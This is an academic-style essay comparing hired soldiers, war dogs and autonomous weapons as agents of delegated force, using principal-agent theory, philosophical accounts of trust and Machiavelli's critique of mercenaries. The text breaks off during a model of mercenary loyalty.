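# Trust and reliability in delegated military force: can a hired soldier or an autonomous weapon be relied upon?

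## What does it mean to delegate force, and to whom is it delegated?

To delegate force is to have someone or something else fight, or stand ready to fight, on one's behalf. Every government does it. To close a border, a government may send soldiers, hire guards from a company, or send dogs with their handlers. For some decades, governments have also had weapons that can select a target and fire on it without a person approving the shot. The state does not fully control any of these agents, so it has to ask whether the agent will do the task and whether the agent gives it the right kind of reason to depend on it. Roughly, a government that has a good answer only to the first question can rely on the agent but not trust it.

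### Principals and agents

Economists and political scientists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the one that carries it out the agent. Employment is the standard example. The employer wants work done, the employee knows best how much of it is getting done, and their interests only partly overlap. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, applied this model to armed forces in his book *Armed Servants* (2003), with elected civilians as the principal and the military as the agent. In *Agency Theory* (2007), the philosopher Deane-Peter Baker explains Feaver's model and defends its use in young democracies, where coups are a real risk.

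Feaver calls it "working" when an agent does what the principal wants and "shirking" when it does not. The second word is a little misleading, because an army that works hard toward a goal its government never chose is also shirking. On this account, civilians want the job done as they asked, with full effort and reasonable skill, but they also want to remain the ones who decide, so a general who wins a battle the cabinet had forbidden has still failed them.

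Before anyone signs a contract, an applicant has every reason to look more diligent than he is, a problem economists call adverse selection. Once the work begins, the agent can serve his own interests at the principal's expense, which is called moral hazard. Baker's example is the car mechanic, who both diagnoses the fault and sells the repair to an owner who knows too little to contradict him. Generals are in the same position when they tell a cabinet how big a threat is and how many troops it will take to meet it.

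A principal can watch the agent more closely or look for agents who already want what the principal wants, and Feaver draws on both remedies. *Private Military Companies and Civil-Military Relations Theory*, Baker's master's thesis applying the model to companies such as Blackwater, lists Feaver's tools roughly from least to most intrusive, from contract incentives and careful selection, through journalists who raise the alarm, to audits and finally taking the task back. Earlier versions of the theory assume that a principal who catches an agent shirking will punish him. Feaver adds that a government cannot assume this when the agent is a heavily armed military.

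### Why fighting is hard to delegate

Suppose a government needs to hold a guard post on the only road into a village, in a district where it is fighting an armed group. The commander responsible is forty kilometres away and has given the post a page of orders: stop and search vehicles, let villagers through, and fire on anyone who attacks. At two in the morning, a pickup speeds down the road with its headlights off. It may be carrying a bomb, or a woman in labour whose husband has turned off the lights because he is afraid of drawing fire from the hills.

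The written instructions don't cover this pickup, and longer instructions would still leave gaps when the next vehicle arrived. U.S. Army doctrine, in a passage reprinted by The Lightning Press, anticipates such gaps. Because enemies will act in ways nobody planned for and routes will become impassable, it holds that subordinates on the spot should be free to decide for themselves in light of what their commander is trying to achieve. That is sensible, but the commander cannot see the decision being made. He will hear about the pickup afterwards, over the radio, from the guard whose conduct is in question.

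Mistakes are also harder to correct when the delegated task is using force. Another garage can fix a badly repaired car, but nobody can take back a burst of machine-gun fire. Holding fire is not a safe default either, because if the pickup does carry a bomb, the people at the post die. An employer who is unsure of a new worker can usually start him on something harmless, but at this post the first hard case may already be lethal.

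### The four agents

**The citizen soldier** serves in uniform in the state's own armed forces, as a conscript or a volunteer. The label is loose. Baker points out in his thesis that the U.S. military does not require its members to be citizens, and regular soldiers draw a salary. The citizen soldier's legal status comes from membership in the armed forces. Members stand in a chain of command and under military law, may lawfully fight, and become prisoners of war if captured.

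**The hired soldier** fights or guards under a commercial contract. Hired soldiers are a minority of the contractors who work with modern armies. *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors* (2018) reports that the U.S. government employed more than 260,000 contractors at the peak of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, in jobs that included cutting hair, serving meals and guarding diplomats. *Contractors or Robots?* (Calcara, 2022) puts 65.3% of contractor personnel in Iraq in base support and only 12.2% in security. The arguments about trust concern the security group, who would stand guard with a rifle.

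Critics often call them mercenaries. In law the word is much narrower. Article 47 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, sets six conditions, which the International Committee of the Red Cross reproduces in the ICRC's *Art. 47 of Protocol I*. A person is a mercenary only if all of them hold:

- Someone recruited the person, at home or abroad, specifically to fight in an armed conflict.
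- The person does take a direct part in the hostilities.
- The person's motive is essentially private gain, and a party to the conflict has promised pay well above what its own soldiers of similar rank and function receive.
- The person does not hold the nationality of any party to the conflict and does not live on land that one of them controls.
- The person does not belong to the armed forces of a party.
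- No outside state sent the person on official duty as a member of its own armed forces.

A person who fails any one of the conditions is not a mercenary under the definition. If the guard at the village post comes from the country at war, he cannot be a mercenary, even if he fights for money. Neither can a foreigner who earns a local soldier's wage or, as the ICRC notes, a foreigner from a neutral state who enlists in the country's army. The ICRC's *International humanitarian law and private military/security companies* therefore concludes that most company employees fall outside the definition. Enrique Bernales Ballesteros, the UN's special rapporteur on mercenaries, complained about the loopholes in his final report in 2003, including how easily a recruit could change nationality to hide that he was a mercenary. A 1989 UN convention makes mercenary activity a crime and extends the term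 to people recruited to overthrow a government, but otherwise repeats the old definition almost word for word. Only 32 states had joined it by the start of 2010.

Most armed contractors are legally civilians. A hired guard who chases off thieves keeps a civilian's protection from attack. If he defends a military position against an opposing armed group, however, he is taking a direct part in hostilities. He loses his protection for as long as he does so, and his captors may try him simply for having fought. *The Montreux Document* (ICRC, 2009), which grew out of talks among seventeen governments, restates the existing rule that a state keeps its obligations under international law when it hires a company. The state is also responsible for violations by contractors who act on its instructions or under its control.

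**The war dog** is an agent only together with its handler, who trains with it, directs it and answers for its use. The dogs nearest to combat today accompany special forces. In *Should We Ban Killer Robots?*, Baker describes dogs that carry cameras into buildings ahead of the soldiers and attack anyone they find armed. The dog does not usually do the killing, though Baker cites an unconfirmed newspaper report that a British dog killed a gunman in Syria in 2018. Dogs have no standing as combatants under the law of war. *When Robots Go To War* describes them as clearly conscious but without responsibilities that anyone could punish them for. At the guard post, the dog might smell explosives in the pickup long before a human could find them, but the handler still has to decide whether to release the dog.

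A dog can also fail its principal without shirking. In the Second World War, the Soviet army trained dogs to carry explosives under German tanks. Crootof (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, recounts that the trainers had used their own diesel tanks, while German tanks ran on petrol, and on the battlefield the dogs went looking for the diesel smell they knew. Neither better pay nor a threat of punishment could have fixed this, because the dogs were doing what they had learned to do.

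An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Crootof, a legal scholar, distinguishes it from landmines, which respond to a preset trigger and so select nothing, and from most armed drones, which need a human operator to choose the target or to attack it. Autonomous weapons have been in service for years. The U.S. Navy's Aegis control system, working with the Phalanx gun, has a mode for when the crew is incapacitated, in which it identifies and engages incoming missiles and aircraft by itself. Israel's Harpy flies over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it. A 2017 review by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which Calcara cites, counted 49 deployed systems able to engage targets with no human involved.

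Scholars disagree about which weapons count as autonomous. Calcara classes Israel's Iron Dome missile defence as merely automated, because it follows fixed rules with largely predictable results, whereas Crootof counts the American ship defences as autonomous. Under the definition used here, either system is autonomous whenever it can choose a target and fire without anyone's approval, regardless of how sophisticated its software is. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) blames an overly broad definition for some of the criticism of these weapons, particularly the charge that they cannot tell legitimate targets from protected people.

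A sentry gun is the obvious candidate for the guard post. South Korea has one, the SGR-A1, on the edge of the demilitarised zone between it and North Korea. The gun allegedly has a fully autonomous setting, though South Korea maintains that it uses the gun only with a human operator. The zone is a relatively easy place to use such a machine because very little there changes. *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors* finds that governments elsewhere also tend to put these systems in fixed positions, away from people, and mostly aim them at objects such as incoming rockets. Using one to guard a road that villagers travel every day would be much harder.

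The sentry gun would probably also need people to look after it. Private companies test and maintain many of these weapons, sometimes at the front. Northrop Grumman, for example, installed and serviced the U.S. Army's automatic rocket defences at forward bases. A government that replaces its hired guards with a machine may therefore end up hiring different contractors to maintain it.

### Why compare a robot with a mercenary?

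The idea of comparing these agents comes from Baker. His book *Just Warriors, Inc.* (2011) asks what, if anything, is morally wrong with fighting under contract. He prefers the phrase "contracted combatants" because "mercenary" already implies condemnation. The word "mercenary" also covers people with little in common. Baker's essay *when morally engaged are they* (2011) contrasts the Flying Tigers, American airmen under contract to China who fought Japan before the United States entered the war, with Bob Denard, who tried four times to overthrow the government of the Comoros. The book's title plays on two meanings of "just". Baker argues that contractors and regular troops are both agents of the state, so contractors are "just" warriors in the sense of "merely" warriors, and whether they are also morally just depends on the same things as it does for anyone in uniform.

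A decade later, Baker applied the comparison to machines. *The Robot Dogs of War* (2021) proposes comparing autonomous weapons with mercenaries, the proverbial dogs of war, and with real military dogs, instead of with the science fiction that colours most discussion of the subject. *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* (2022) extends the argument to book length, includes a chapter on trust and reliability, and argues against a ban. Baker objects that the Terminator raises the wrong question, because a machine with human-level general intelligence might itself be answerable for what it did, whereas the weapons now at issue plainly are not, and many of them run on fairly simple algorithms. His confidence that general AI was far off looks less justified now than it did in 2022, but the distinction still holds because a missile that homes in on radar signals needs no general intelligence.

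The method tests whether an objection is applied consistently. For example, one objection to autonomous weapons is that nobody can punish them. Nobody can usefully punish a dog either, and armies use dogs. Someone who presses the objection must condemn war dogs too, name some further difference between the dog and the machine, or concede that the lack of punishment does not settle the matter. This is a good way to find out what an objection rests on. It is weaker as a defence of the weapons, because it depends on our comfort with the older agent, in this case the dog. Baker knows of no published objection to using dogs as weapons beyond concern for the dogs themselves. That may show that the practice is sound, or only that few people have examined it.

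The choice of comparison can also decide whether an autonomous weapon seems lawful before anyone has argued the question. Crootof's example is distinction, the rule that attackers may target only combatants and military objects. If an autonomous weapon is like other weapons, it is lawful so long as a commander can use it in a discriminating way. If it is like a soldier, it must tell fighters from civilians by itself, which most observers in 2018 agreed it could not do. Crootof thinks animals are in many ways the best comparison available, since they too act independently and cannot learn the law of war. But a dog keeps some will of its own whatever its handler wants, while an operator can switch a weapon to a mode that requires human approval, an engineer can rewrite its software, and an enemy who breaks into that software can take complete control of the weapon.

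The last possibility matters at the guard post because an enemy might bribe the hired guard or distract the dog, but could not control either of them remotely. Armies also tolerate unpredictable dogs only after long training, for limited tasks, and with a handler close enough to call them back. The comparison with dogs can reassure us about the sentry gun only if the gun works under similar conditions.

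## How do reliance, trust and trustworthiness differ?

A commander who posts a guard on the village road plans the rest of the night around him, sending patrols elsewhere and letting the reserve sleep. Philosophers call this reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* quotes Richard Holton, for whom relying on an event means planning on the supposition that it will happen. Reliance does not require certainty. A commander with only one guard to send may seriously doubt him and rely on him anyway. He could rely in the same way on a dog, a sentry gun, or the river that protects the far side of the village.

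Whether a commander is wise to rely on a guard depends largely on reliability, the probability that the agent performs a stated task, in stated conditions, with a stated user. Trust and trustworthiness differ from reliance and reliability, and from each other. Trust is the commander's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property that the guard has or lacks. Commanders often trust people who go on to let them down and suspect people who would have served them well. *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, a draft by the philosopher Karen Jones, compares trust to fear and trustworthiness to danger. People can fear harmless things, but fear is fitting only when its object is dangerous, and trust is fitting only when its object is trustworthy.

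We usually trust people only with particular things. A commander may trust a guard to search vehicles but not to look after the cash box. He depends on the guard to be competent and willing, and to understand the limits of what he has been trusted to do. Annette Baier gives the example of a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. Even if she means well, she has failed the parents, much as a general fails the cabinet if he fights a battle it had forbidden, even if he wins.

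Nothing said so far distinguishes trust from careful reliance. Most philosophers think trust is reliance with something added, but they have argued for forty years about what that is.

### The betrayal test

Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the article that began the modern debate, proposed the usual way of telling trust from reliance, which is to ask how it would be reasonable to react to a failure. Baier's example is Immanuel Kant, who kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been late and annoyed, but he would not have let them down. Someone who trusts can be betrayed as well as disappointed.

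Kirton compares two cases in *Matters of Trust as Matters of Attachment Security*. John has a deadline and plans to eat food that his flatmate Elis is about to buy, which he can take from the shared fridge without Elis noticing. Maria also has a deadline, but her flatmate Izzy has promised to buy her dinner. If neither flatmate goes to the shop, John and Maria are equally hungry, but only Maria has been wronged. Similarly, a guard who sells the guard post's password to the armed group betrays the commander, while a sentry gun whose sensor ices over does not, although the commander may blame the company that maintains it.

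The test has exceptions. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while half expecting him to misuse it, because they hope the gesture will make him more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, and the teenager would hardly betray it by denting the bumper. Accidental failures aren't betrayals either, as when a guard collapses with appendicitis and leaves the road open. And betrayal does not require trust. Kirton repeats the philosopher Katherine Hawley's example of Judas, who betrayed Jesus even though Jesus distrusted him. The test therefore picks out the relationships in which trust and distrust both make sense. A commander has such a relationship with a guard he suspects but posts for want of anyone better, but he does not have one with the river.

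### What turns reliance into trust?

On what Jones calls the risk-assessment view, to trust people is to judge that the risk of relying on them is low, and people are trustworthy if they are willing to perform, for whatever reason. The standard objection is that this erases the difference between trust and reliance that the betrayal test showed, since Kant's neighbours also thought their risk was low. *From Trust to Trustworthiness* adds that a concept covering every kind of dependence is too mixed to explain anything, such as why people cooperate. A defender can answer that the line between trust and reliance was never clear, and Jones admits that philosophers' intuitions conflict over whether depending on another person's fear counts as trust. If a commander is choosing between two guards with long records of exactly the work he needs done, he may only need to know how likely each is to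 perform. But if the records don't cover the situation, he has to ask why each guard performed as he did.

Russell Hardin explains trustworthiness by self-interest. On his "encapsulated interest" account, trustworthy people want to keep up their relationship with the person who trusts them, so they come to treat that person's interests as part of their own. A security company hoping for a new contract fits this description well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He reliably looks after every interest of theirs that they know to be at stake, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. Hardin's account still explains a lot of dealings between people who know little about each other beyond where their interests lie. Its weakness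 matters for guard duty, though, because wanting to keep a relationship going gives the agent a reason to protect only those interests whose neglect the other party might discover.

For Baier, trust is reliance on another person's goodwill toward oneself, rather than on their habits, their fear, or motives that have nothing to do with oneself. This explains why trust can be betrayed, since someone who counts on goodwill may meet with indifference. Goodwill can also coexist with other motives. A customer may rely on the shopkeeper's wish for profit to keep poisoned food off the shelves and also trust him not to want her harmed. But if the shop has to post security guards against poisoners, she is relying on her fellow shoppers' fear of the guards because she no longer trusts them.

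Critics reply that we trust many strangers without supposing that they wish us well. Baier allows the goodwill to be minimal, and she counts soldiers who put out a white flag as trusting the enemy not to fire. But the enemy's restraint is goodwill only in a very loose sense. Jones once defended a goodwill account and took goodwill to include conscientiousness, but later gave up the account because a term that broad becomes a "meaningless catchall" for any positive motive.

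Holton found a different problem with the goodwill account, which is that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. Goodwill theorists have tried to repair it. Zac Cogley proposes that trusting people involves believing that they owe us goodwill, which no trickster believes about his victim. Jones's early version added that the person who trusts expects the other person to be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them.

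Holton places the extra element in the attitude of the person who trusts, rather than in the agent's motives. Trust, he argues, is reliance from a "participant stance", the stance we take toward people whom we hold responsible for what they do, and it includes a readiness to feel betrayed. Kirton explains that this solves the trickster problem because the trickster treats his victim as an instrument and would not resent her for seeing through him. Cogley argues, using the fraudster Bernard Madoff as his example, that the problem remains on plausible assumptions about what the stance involves. Hawley objects that the stance is too common to distinguish trust from reliance. Her partner might come to rely on her to make dinner every night, and treat her as a responsible person throughout, without having any right to feel betrayed on the evening she doesn't cook. Margaret Urban Walker refines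 the account by adding that people who trust have expectations about what others should do, not just predictions about what they will do. That sounds right, but it doesn't explain when anyone is entitled to such an expectation.

Jones's later account starts from what the concepts of trust and trustworthiness are for. Villagers can hold back a river with embankments, but the river cannot anticipate what they will do. A dog can anticipate another dog's behaviour by reading its threat or invitation to play, and adjust. People can also notice that someone else's plans depend on them and treat that as a reason to act. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, Jones argues that we need separate words for trust and trustworthiness to mark and encourage this ability. Trustworthy people are competent and respond directly to the fact that someone is counting on them. They may act from love, duty or professional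 pride, so long as indifference or ill will does not stop them from responding.

This excludes cases where someone is trusted without knowing it, because nobody can respond to a dependence she is unaware of. Baier thinks people constantly trust one another in this way. Jones can accept excluding some cases, because she is asking which concept would be worth having and allows that the answer might revise the one we use. She also denies that trustworthiness is a virtue, because two people can count on someone to do incompatible things, and being trustworthy to one may then require her to fail the other. The guard is in that position if the commander is counting on him to stop every vehicle and a frightened husband is counting on him to let the pickup through.

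On Hawley's simpler account, to trust people to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. To distrust them is to believe that they have the commitment but decline to rely on them to meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives her example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch because he misjudges quantities. Someone who lives off his leftovers relies on him but has no complaint if he one day brings the right amount. If the two regularly eat together and discuss the next day's menu, he has begun to take on a commitment, and he should apologize if he fails to bring lunch. Hawley holds that a person who keeps a commitment is trustworthy in that respect, whatever the motive.

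Kirton bases his objection to Hawley's account on a case retold by the psychiatrist Judith Herman. A navy veteran whose ship had sunk spent about twelve hours in the water before a destroyer arrived. The rescuers took the officers first, though they were already in lifeboats. The veteran and eight or nine others clung to a raft for another six or seven hours, and some of the enlisted men drowned. The rescuers had followed a procedure that the veteran knew about, but he still felt betrayed. Kirton considers the reply that nobody had actually betrayed the veteran, but rejects it because he wants a theory of trust to explain the feeling, which he traces to our need to matter to the people we belong with. That is a fair demand on a theory of what trusting is like. But a principal who wants to know what an agent owes him is asking a different question, and for that question the distinction between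 feeling betrayed and being betrayed preserves much of Hawley's account.

Philosophers have not agreed on any of these accounts, and most are still looking for a single attitude that counts as trust. Simpson (2023), in *Trust*, thinks this search is misguided because people stretch the word to fit new uses. He thinks philosophers should instead ask why trust matters and what reasons support it.

### Watching the agent

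A principal worried about shirking can always watch the agent more closely, but trusting people partly means not doing so. In her 1991 lectures, *Trust*, Baier describes trust as giving others discretion over something one cares about and waiting a while before asking them to account for it. In an example from her earlier article, a parent sends a child to post a letter, and the child finds the mailbox sealed, as happens in Washington on Inauguration Day. The parent never mentioned sealed mailboxes but trusts the child to do something sensible, such as bringing the letter home. The unlit pickup presents the guard with the same kind of problem, with lives at stake.

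Checking reduces this discretion. If one person trusts another to drive straight home after work but then secretly follows the car all the way, the follower no longer seems to be trusting, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Heavy checking can also damage the relationship it was meant to secure. Baier observes that a self-respecting builder may quit if the client stands over her and questions every move.

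Other precautions do not damage trust. Parents who buy extra insurance when they lend a teenager the car can still trust him, because the policy covers the loss without anyone inspecting his driving. Baier thinks dropping in on a babysitter unannounced is offensive, but arranging a phone call with a new one is sensible. She doubts that any rule could settle how much to check, and considers when to audit one of the hard questions.

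Suppose the commander installs a camera at the post with a live feed to his headquarters. The guard probably behaves better, but the commander is now relying partly on the guard's fear of dismissal. He is also learning only how the guard acts in front of a camera, so he knows less than he thinks about what the guard will do if the feed fails. Simpson argues more generally that people who comply because of a threat lose their reason to comply once they find a way around it, whereas people who have accepted someone's trust keep their reason through many more changes of circumstance. Surveillance also takes staff away from other work to do what economists call "guard labour".

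The commander may still be right to keep the camera. Simpson concedes that trust is unstable when betrayal is attractive and carries little penalty, or when the trusted person gives in easily to temptation, and a guard whom the armed group has tried to bribe may meet both conditions. The villagers would also bear the risk if the commander removed the camera to avoid showing distrust. He can look for precautions that work like the insurance policy. Concrete blocks that force vehicles to slow down two hundred metres out give the guard more time and cast no doubt on him. A radio check at fixed hours resembles the call to the babysitter. The camera helps with the pickup only if someone at headquarters is ready to decide within seconds whether to shoot, and in that case the guard no longer makes the decision.

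The commander avoids most of this with a sentry gun. He can test it every morning and inspect its logs without causing offense or resentment. More checking takes money and time, but it can't crowd out the gun's trust because the gun never had any.

### Other names for the distinction

Writers on military robots often use different labels. Martin Hollis distinguished predictive from normative trust, and Simpson used this distinction in earlier work on robot armies. Predictive trust is reliance, as the term is used here, backed by a belief that the other party will perform. Normative trust is relying on someone to take you into account when deciding how to act. It is close to Paul Faulkner's "affective trust", in which the person who trusts expects the other to prove dependable, thinks that she ought to, and expects her to do so for that reason. Heather Roff and David Danks distinguish thin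 from thick trust by how well a person understands the agent.

According to Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman studied how ordinary people use and understand words connected with trust, and found that the words fall into four groups: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. A question about trust can therefore concern up to four qualities. Reliable and capable make up performance trust, and sincere and ethical make up moral trust. People tend to ask about performance when they deal with machines, and about both performance and morality when they deal with other people.

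Performance trust is roughly reliance on an agent one judges reliable. Moral trust covers much of what Baier and the others add, but the match is inexact because Malle and Ullman studied what people mean by their words. They found that people have a use for the word "sincere", but we cannot infer from this whether a gun could be sincere.

Wood applies the categories to an AI system that finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons onto them without ever checking for civilians nearby. It does well on capability and reliability but shows no restraint. A second system with safeguards would strike less dependably but might be more ethical. This is a useful warning against rating weapons on a single scale, but part of the contrast comes from how Wood describes the task. Holding fire counts as a failure if the task is simply to hit vehicles. But if the task excludes strikes that would kill too many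 civilians, a reliable system has to hold fire in those cases, and the first system is the unreliable one. Wood does point out that much depends on the mission, since a highly lethal drone might seem trustworthy to an army fighting another army and quite untrustworthy to peacekeepers.

### Reliable, trustworthy or merely trusted

Imagine a guard at the village post with a perfect record. He searches every car by the book because his company reviews the recordings, and he does not care whether the villagers live or die. He is reliable. On Baier's account he is not trustworthy, because he does not act from goodwill, but on Hawley's account he is, at least for this job, because he keeps his commitment and his motives don't matter. By Hawley's standard, something at the post can be reliable without being trustworthy only if it has no commitment to keep. A shepherd's dogs that bark from the hillside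 at any vehicle after dark are an example, and the commander could safely rely on them as his alarm.

A guard can also be trustworthy but unreliable, even though trustworthiness includes competence. A guard who cannot see well enough to read a number plate is not trustworthy for the work, however devoted he is. But a guard can have the skill and the will and still fail one night in five because fog hides the road. His reliability varies with conditions he cannot control. Baier retells a John Updike story in which a father coaxes his three-year-old son to jump into a swimming pool and misses the catch. The boy goes under, the father pulls him out, and the boy trusts him for the rest of his childhood. Baier thinks this less strange than it looks, since incompetence is easier to cure than ill will. The commander should therefore give the guard in the fog better lights or a second lookout, though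 neither would do much about a guard who is taking the armed group's money.

The commander may trust that corrupt guard, who arrived with excellent references but sleeps through half his shifts and sells patrol times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes trust that is justified, for example by good evidence, from trust that is well-grounded because the other person really is trustworthy. If the references looked sound and the commander checked them, his trust is justified but not well-grounded.

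### Which accounts make room for a machine?

These are the results of applying the accounts to three of the agents that might stand at the post. The entries for the dog are the least certain, because philosophers of trust have mostly had people in mind.

| Account | Hired guard | War dog | Sentry gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Yes, if failure is unlikely enough | Yes, on the same terms | Yes, on the same terms |
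| Hardin: encapsulated interest | Yes, while he wants to keep the relationship | Perhaps, by its handler | No, it has no interests |
| Baier: goodwill | Yes, if he means well | Perhaps, by its handler | No, it has no will |
| Holton: participant stance | Yes | Only by mistake | Only by mistake |
| Jones: responsiveness | Yes, if others' dependence on him weighs with him | No | No |
| Hawley: commitment | Yes, if he can be expected to keep his word | No | No |

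On the risk-assessment view, the gun can be trusted, because "trust" here means what other views call reliance. Supporters of the view usually speak of a willingness to perform, which the gun lacks, but if only the probability of performance matters, this is just a problem of wording.

Holton's account is unusual because it makes trust depend on what the person who trusts is doing. A lonely sentry could treat the gun as a comrade and feel betrayed when it jams. He would be mistaken about what kind of thing the gun is, but on Holton's account he might still be trusting it.

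The gun does not qualify for trust on Hawley's account either, because it cannot owe anything to anybody and so cannot have a commitment. Hawley ignores motives and allows roles and circumstances to confer commitments, but having a role is not enough. A bookshelf has a role too, and Hawley uses a collapsing shelf as an example of something that disappoints us without betraying us.

None of these exclusions depends on the gun being man-made. Jones wrote in 1996, in a passage quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that machinery is fit only for reliance but that agents, "natural or artificial", are fit for trust. Her artificial agents were firms and government bodies. A machine that could recognise that the villagers were depending on it, and treat their dependence as a reason to act, would meet her later definition, while the dog still would not. Today's sentry guns respond instead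 to a shape and a movement on the road. Baier gave "a well-programmed robot" as an example of something that leaps into action on cue. She held that this alone does not make it trustworthy, because trustworthy people sometimes have to do what nobody expected of them.

Anyone who accepts her view can still trust the engineers who certified the gun and the officer who chose its settings, because they have commitments. If the gun fires on the pickup and kills a woman in labour, her husband can sensibly feel betrayed by the army that put it on the road, but not by the gun.

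## Are hired soldiers less trustworthy than other soldiers?

On most accounts of trust, the hired guard at the village post is at least the kind of agent one can trust. The old complaint is that he will let people down when it matters, because he came for the money. Niccolò Machiavelli gave this complaint the form that philosophers still discuss. As an official of the Florentine republic, he had raised a citizen militia so that the city could stop depending on hired troops.

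### Machiavelli's case

In *The Prince*, written around 1513, Machiavelli divides a ruler's forces into the ruler's own troops, mercenaries, auxiliaries (troops on loan from another ruler) and mixtures of these. He calls mercenaries and auxiliaries "useless and dangerous". He argues that mercenaries stay in the field only for a small wage, which nobody is willing to die for, so they serve happily in peacetime, when they rob their employer, and run away when war comes.

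He adds that even the mercenaries who fight do so as little as possible. His examples, all of which Feaver would call shirking, come from Italian companies. They took prisoners instead of killing, and released them without ransom. They did not attack towns at night, fortify their camps or campaign in winter. They also disparaged infantry, because a captain living on his pay could not feed many foot soldiers, while a modest number of horsemen made him important.

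Machiavelli argues that a mercenary captain is a danger to his employer whether or not he is able, even if he is brave. An able captain will seek his own greatness by turning on his employer or by attacking people his employer wanted left alone, and one who is not able will lose the war. Screening applicants more carefully, the usual remedy for adverse selection, does not help here because the ability the employer is looking for is what makes the captain a threat.

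Most of the examples in *How Many Kinds of Soldiery There Are, and Concerning Mercenaries*, the twelfth chapter of *The Prince*, come from Italy. Milan hired Francesco Sforza to fight Venice. He beat the Venetians at Caravaggio in 1448, then joined them against Milan, and by 1450 he ruled the city. Another hired captain, Carmagnola, won battles for Venice and then lost interest in the war. The Venetians no longer expected to win under him but did not dare let him go, so they executed him in 1432.

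Machiavelli anticipates the objection that anyone with an army will behave like this, hired or not. He answers that a prince should command in person, and that a republic should send its own citizens, recall those who turn out badly, and use the law to stop the good ones from exceeding their orders. This concedes that a citizen general may be as ambitious as Sforza; the difference is that the republic can dismiss and punish him. On this point, at least, Machiavelli's case against mercenaries rests on the employer's lack of control over them, not on their characters.

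In the thirteenth chapter of The Prince, Machiavelli argues that auxiliaries are worse than mercenaries because they arrive united and already obey someone else, whereas a mercenary company needs time after a victory before it can harm its employer. He also warns that relying on foreign troops weakens a ruler's own army. His example is Louis XI of France, who disbanded his infantry and hired Swiss soldiers. The French cavalry grew so used to fighting beside the Swiss that it could no longer win without them.

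Machiavelli's argument is weakest on captains who stayed loyal. John Hawkwood, an Englishman who served Florence, never betrayed it, but Machiavelli says that Hawkwood never won a great victory, so nobody can know whether he would have stayed loyal after one. Other captains, Machiavelli says, had rivals watching them or ambitions elsewhere. If he can explain away every loyal captain, no record could ever count in a mercenary's favour. He is right, though, that loyalty proves little in someone who never had the chance to profit from disloyalty. His own remedy, a militia, had a poor record too. In 1512, the year before he wrote the book, it fled when experienced Spanish troops attacked Prato, and the republic fell.

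### Will, power and motive

Baker finds three objections to mercenaries in Machiavelli: they have too little will to fight, political power tempts them, and they fight from the wrong motive. Baker draws on a 1992 paper by Anthony Coady and on Lynch and Walsh's *The Good Mercenary* (2000).

Baker doubts that mercenaries lack the will to fight. Even if they did, he argues, this would not be a moral failing, because we would call such a person feeble or hopeless, not wicked. He thinks the opposite worry, that some of them enjoy killing, is more serious. His answer works as an account of what makes being a mercenary wrong, but it does not help a commander, who loses the guard post if the guard runs away, whether or not running away is a moral failing. Evidence has to settle whether mercenaries are reliable.

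The evidence is mixed. Sean McFate, a former military contractor, writes for NDU Press (2019) that American forces needed four hours to drive off 500 mercenaries in Syria. By July 2007, according to a Reuters count that Baker cites, more than 1,000 contractors had died in Iraq and Afghanistan. Many of the dead were drivers and labourers, so the count shows that people will risk death for pay, but not that they will hold a position under attack. Calcara recalls that guards from a company called Blue Mountain abandoned their posts during the 2012 attack on the U.S. consulate in Benghazi. Two security contractors working for the CIA died defending Americans in the same attack. Both groups were paid, but the Blue Mountain guards had no guns.

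Baker answers the objection that mercenaries might seize political power by arguing that a country's own army is at least as tempted to do so, and that mercenaries may even be the safer choice. The objection concerns reliability, because a government wants to know how likely its soldiers are to overthrow it. It also concerns trustworthiness, because a captain who overthrows the government that hired him breaks a commitment and betrays his employers. Baker's reply is that hired soldiers are no worse than others, but both could still be dangerous.

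The objection about motive bears most directly on trustworthiness. Baker answers it in *Are mercenaries just warriors?*, an essay for Philosophy Press. He argues that most people work partly for pay, and that we honour front-line soldiers who collect a monthly salary. He distinguishes them from people who would do anything for money, whom Lynch and Walsh call "lucrepaths". He thinks lucrepaths are a small minority of contractors and exist in every occupation. Fraser's *The Reluctant Mercenary* gives a counterexample to the idea that mercenaries care only about pay. Claire Chennault, who commanded the Flying Tigers, wrote in his private diary that he hoped to be of service to the Chinese people.

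According to an essay for Oxford University Press (2014), some contractors act well, but money will often matter more to contractors than to regular soldiers. That is plausible, and Baker's examples do not refute it, because a claim about what is usual can have exceptions. But it gives a commander little help in judging a particular guard, and it may misdescribe why he wants the money. Fraser argues that some hired soldiers, particularly veterans who struggle in civilian life, take the work because they have no decent alternative. He quotes an account of thirteen British and American mercenaries tried in Angola in 1976. They wanted money, but calling them greedy would not be quite right, because their reasons for enlisting included unemployment, family trouble and a longing to be back in uniform.

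A guard who cares only about pay can be trustworthy on Hawley's account of trust but not on Baier's. Even on Hawley's account, the commander needs to know what the guard will do if someone offers him more money.

### A model of loyalty for pay

A simple model shows when a company that cares only about money will keep its contract. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the company makes a profit of 10 on each contract, and that after each one there is a probability *d* that its employer survives and hires it again. Its expected profit from later contracts is 10*d* + 10*d*² + 10*d*³ and so on, which adds up to 10*d*/(1 − *d*). If it deserts, it also has a one-in-ten chance of paying a fine of 50, an expected punishment of 5. The company stays loyal as long as

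gain from deserting < value of future contracts + expected punishment.

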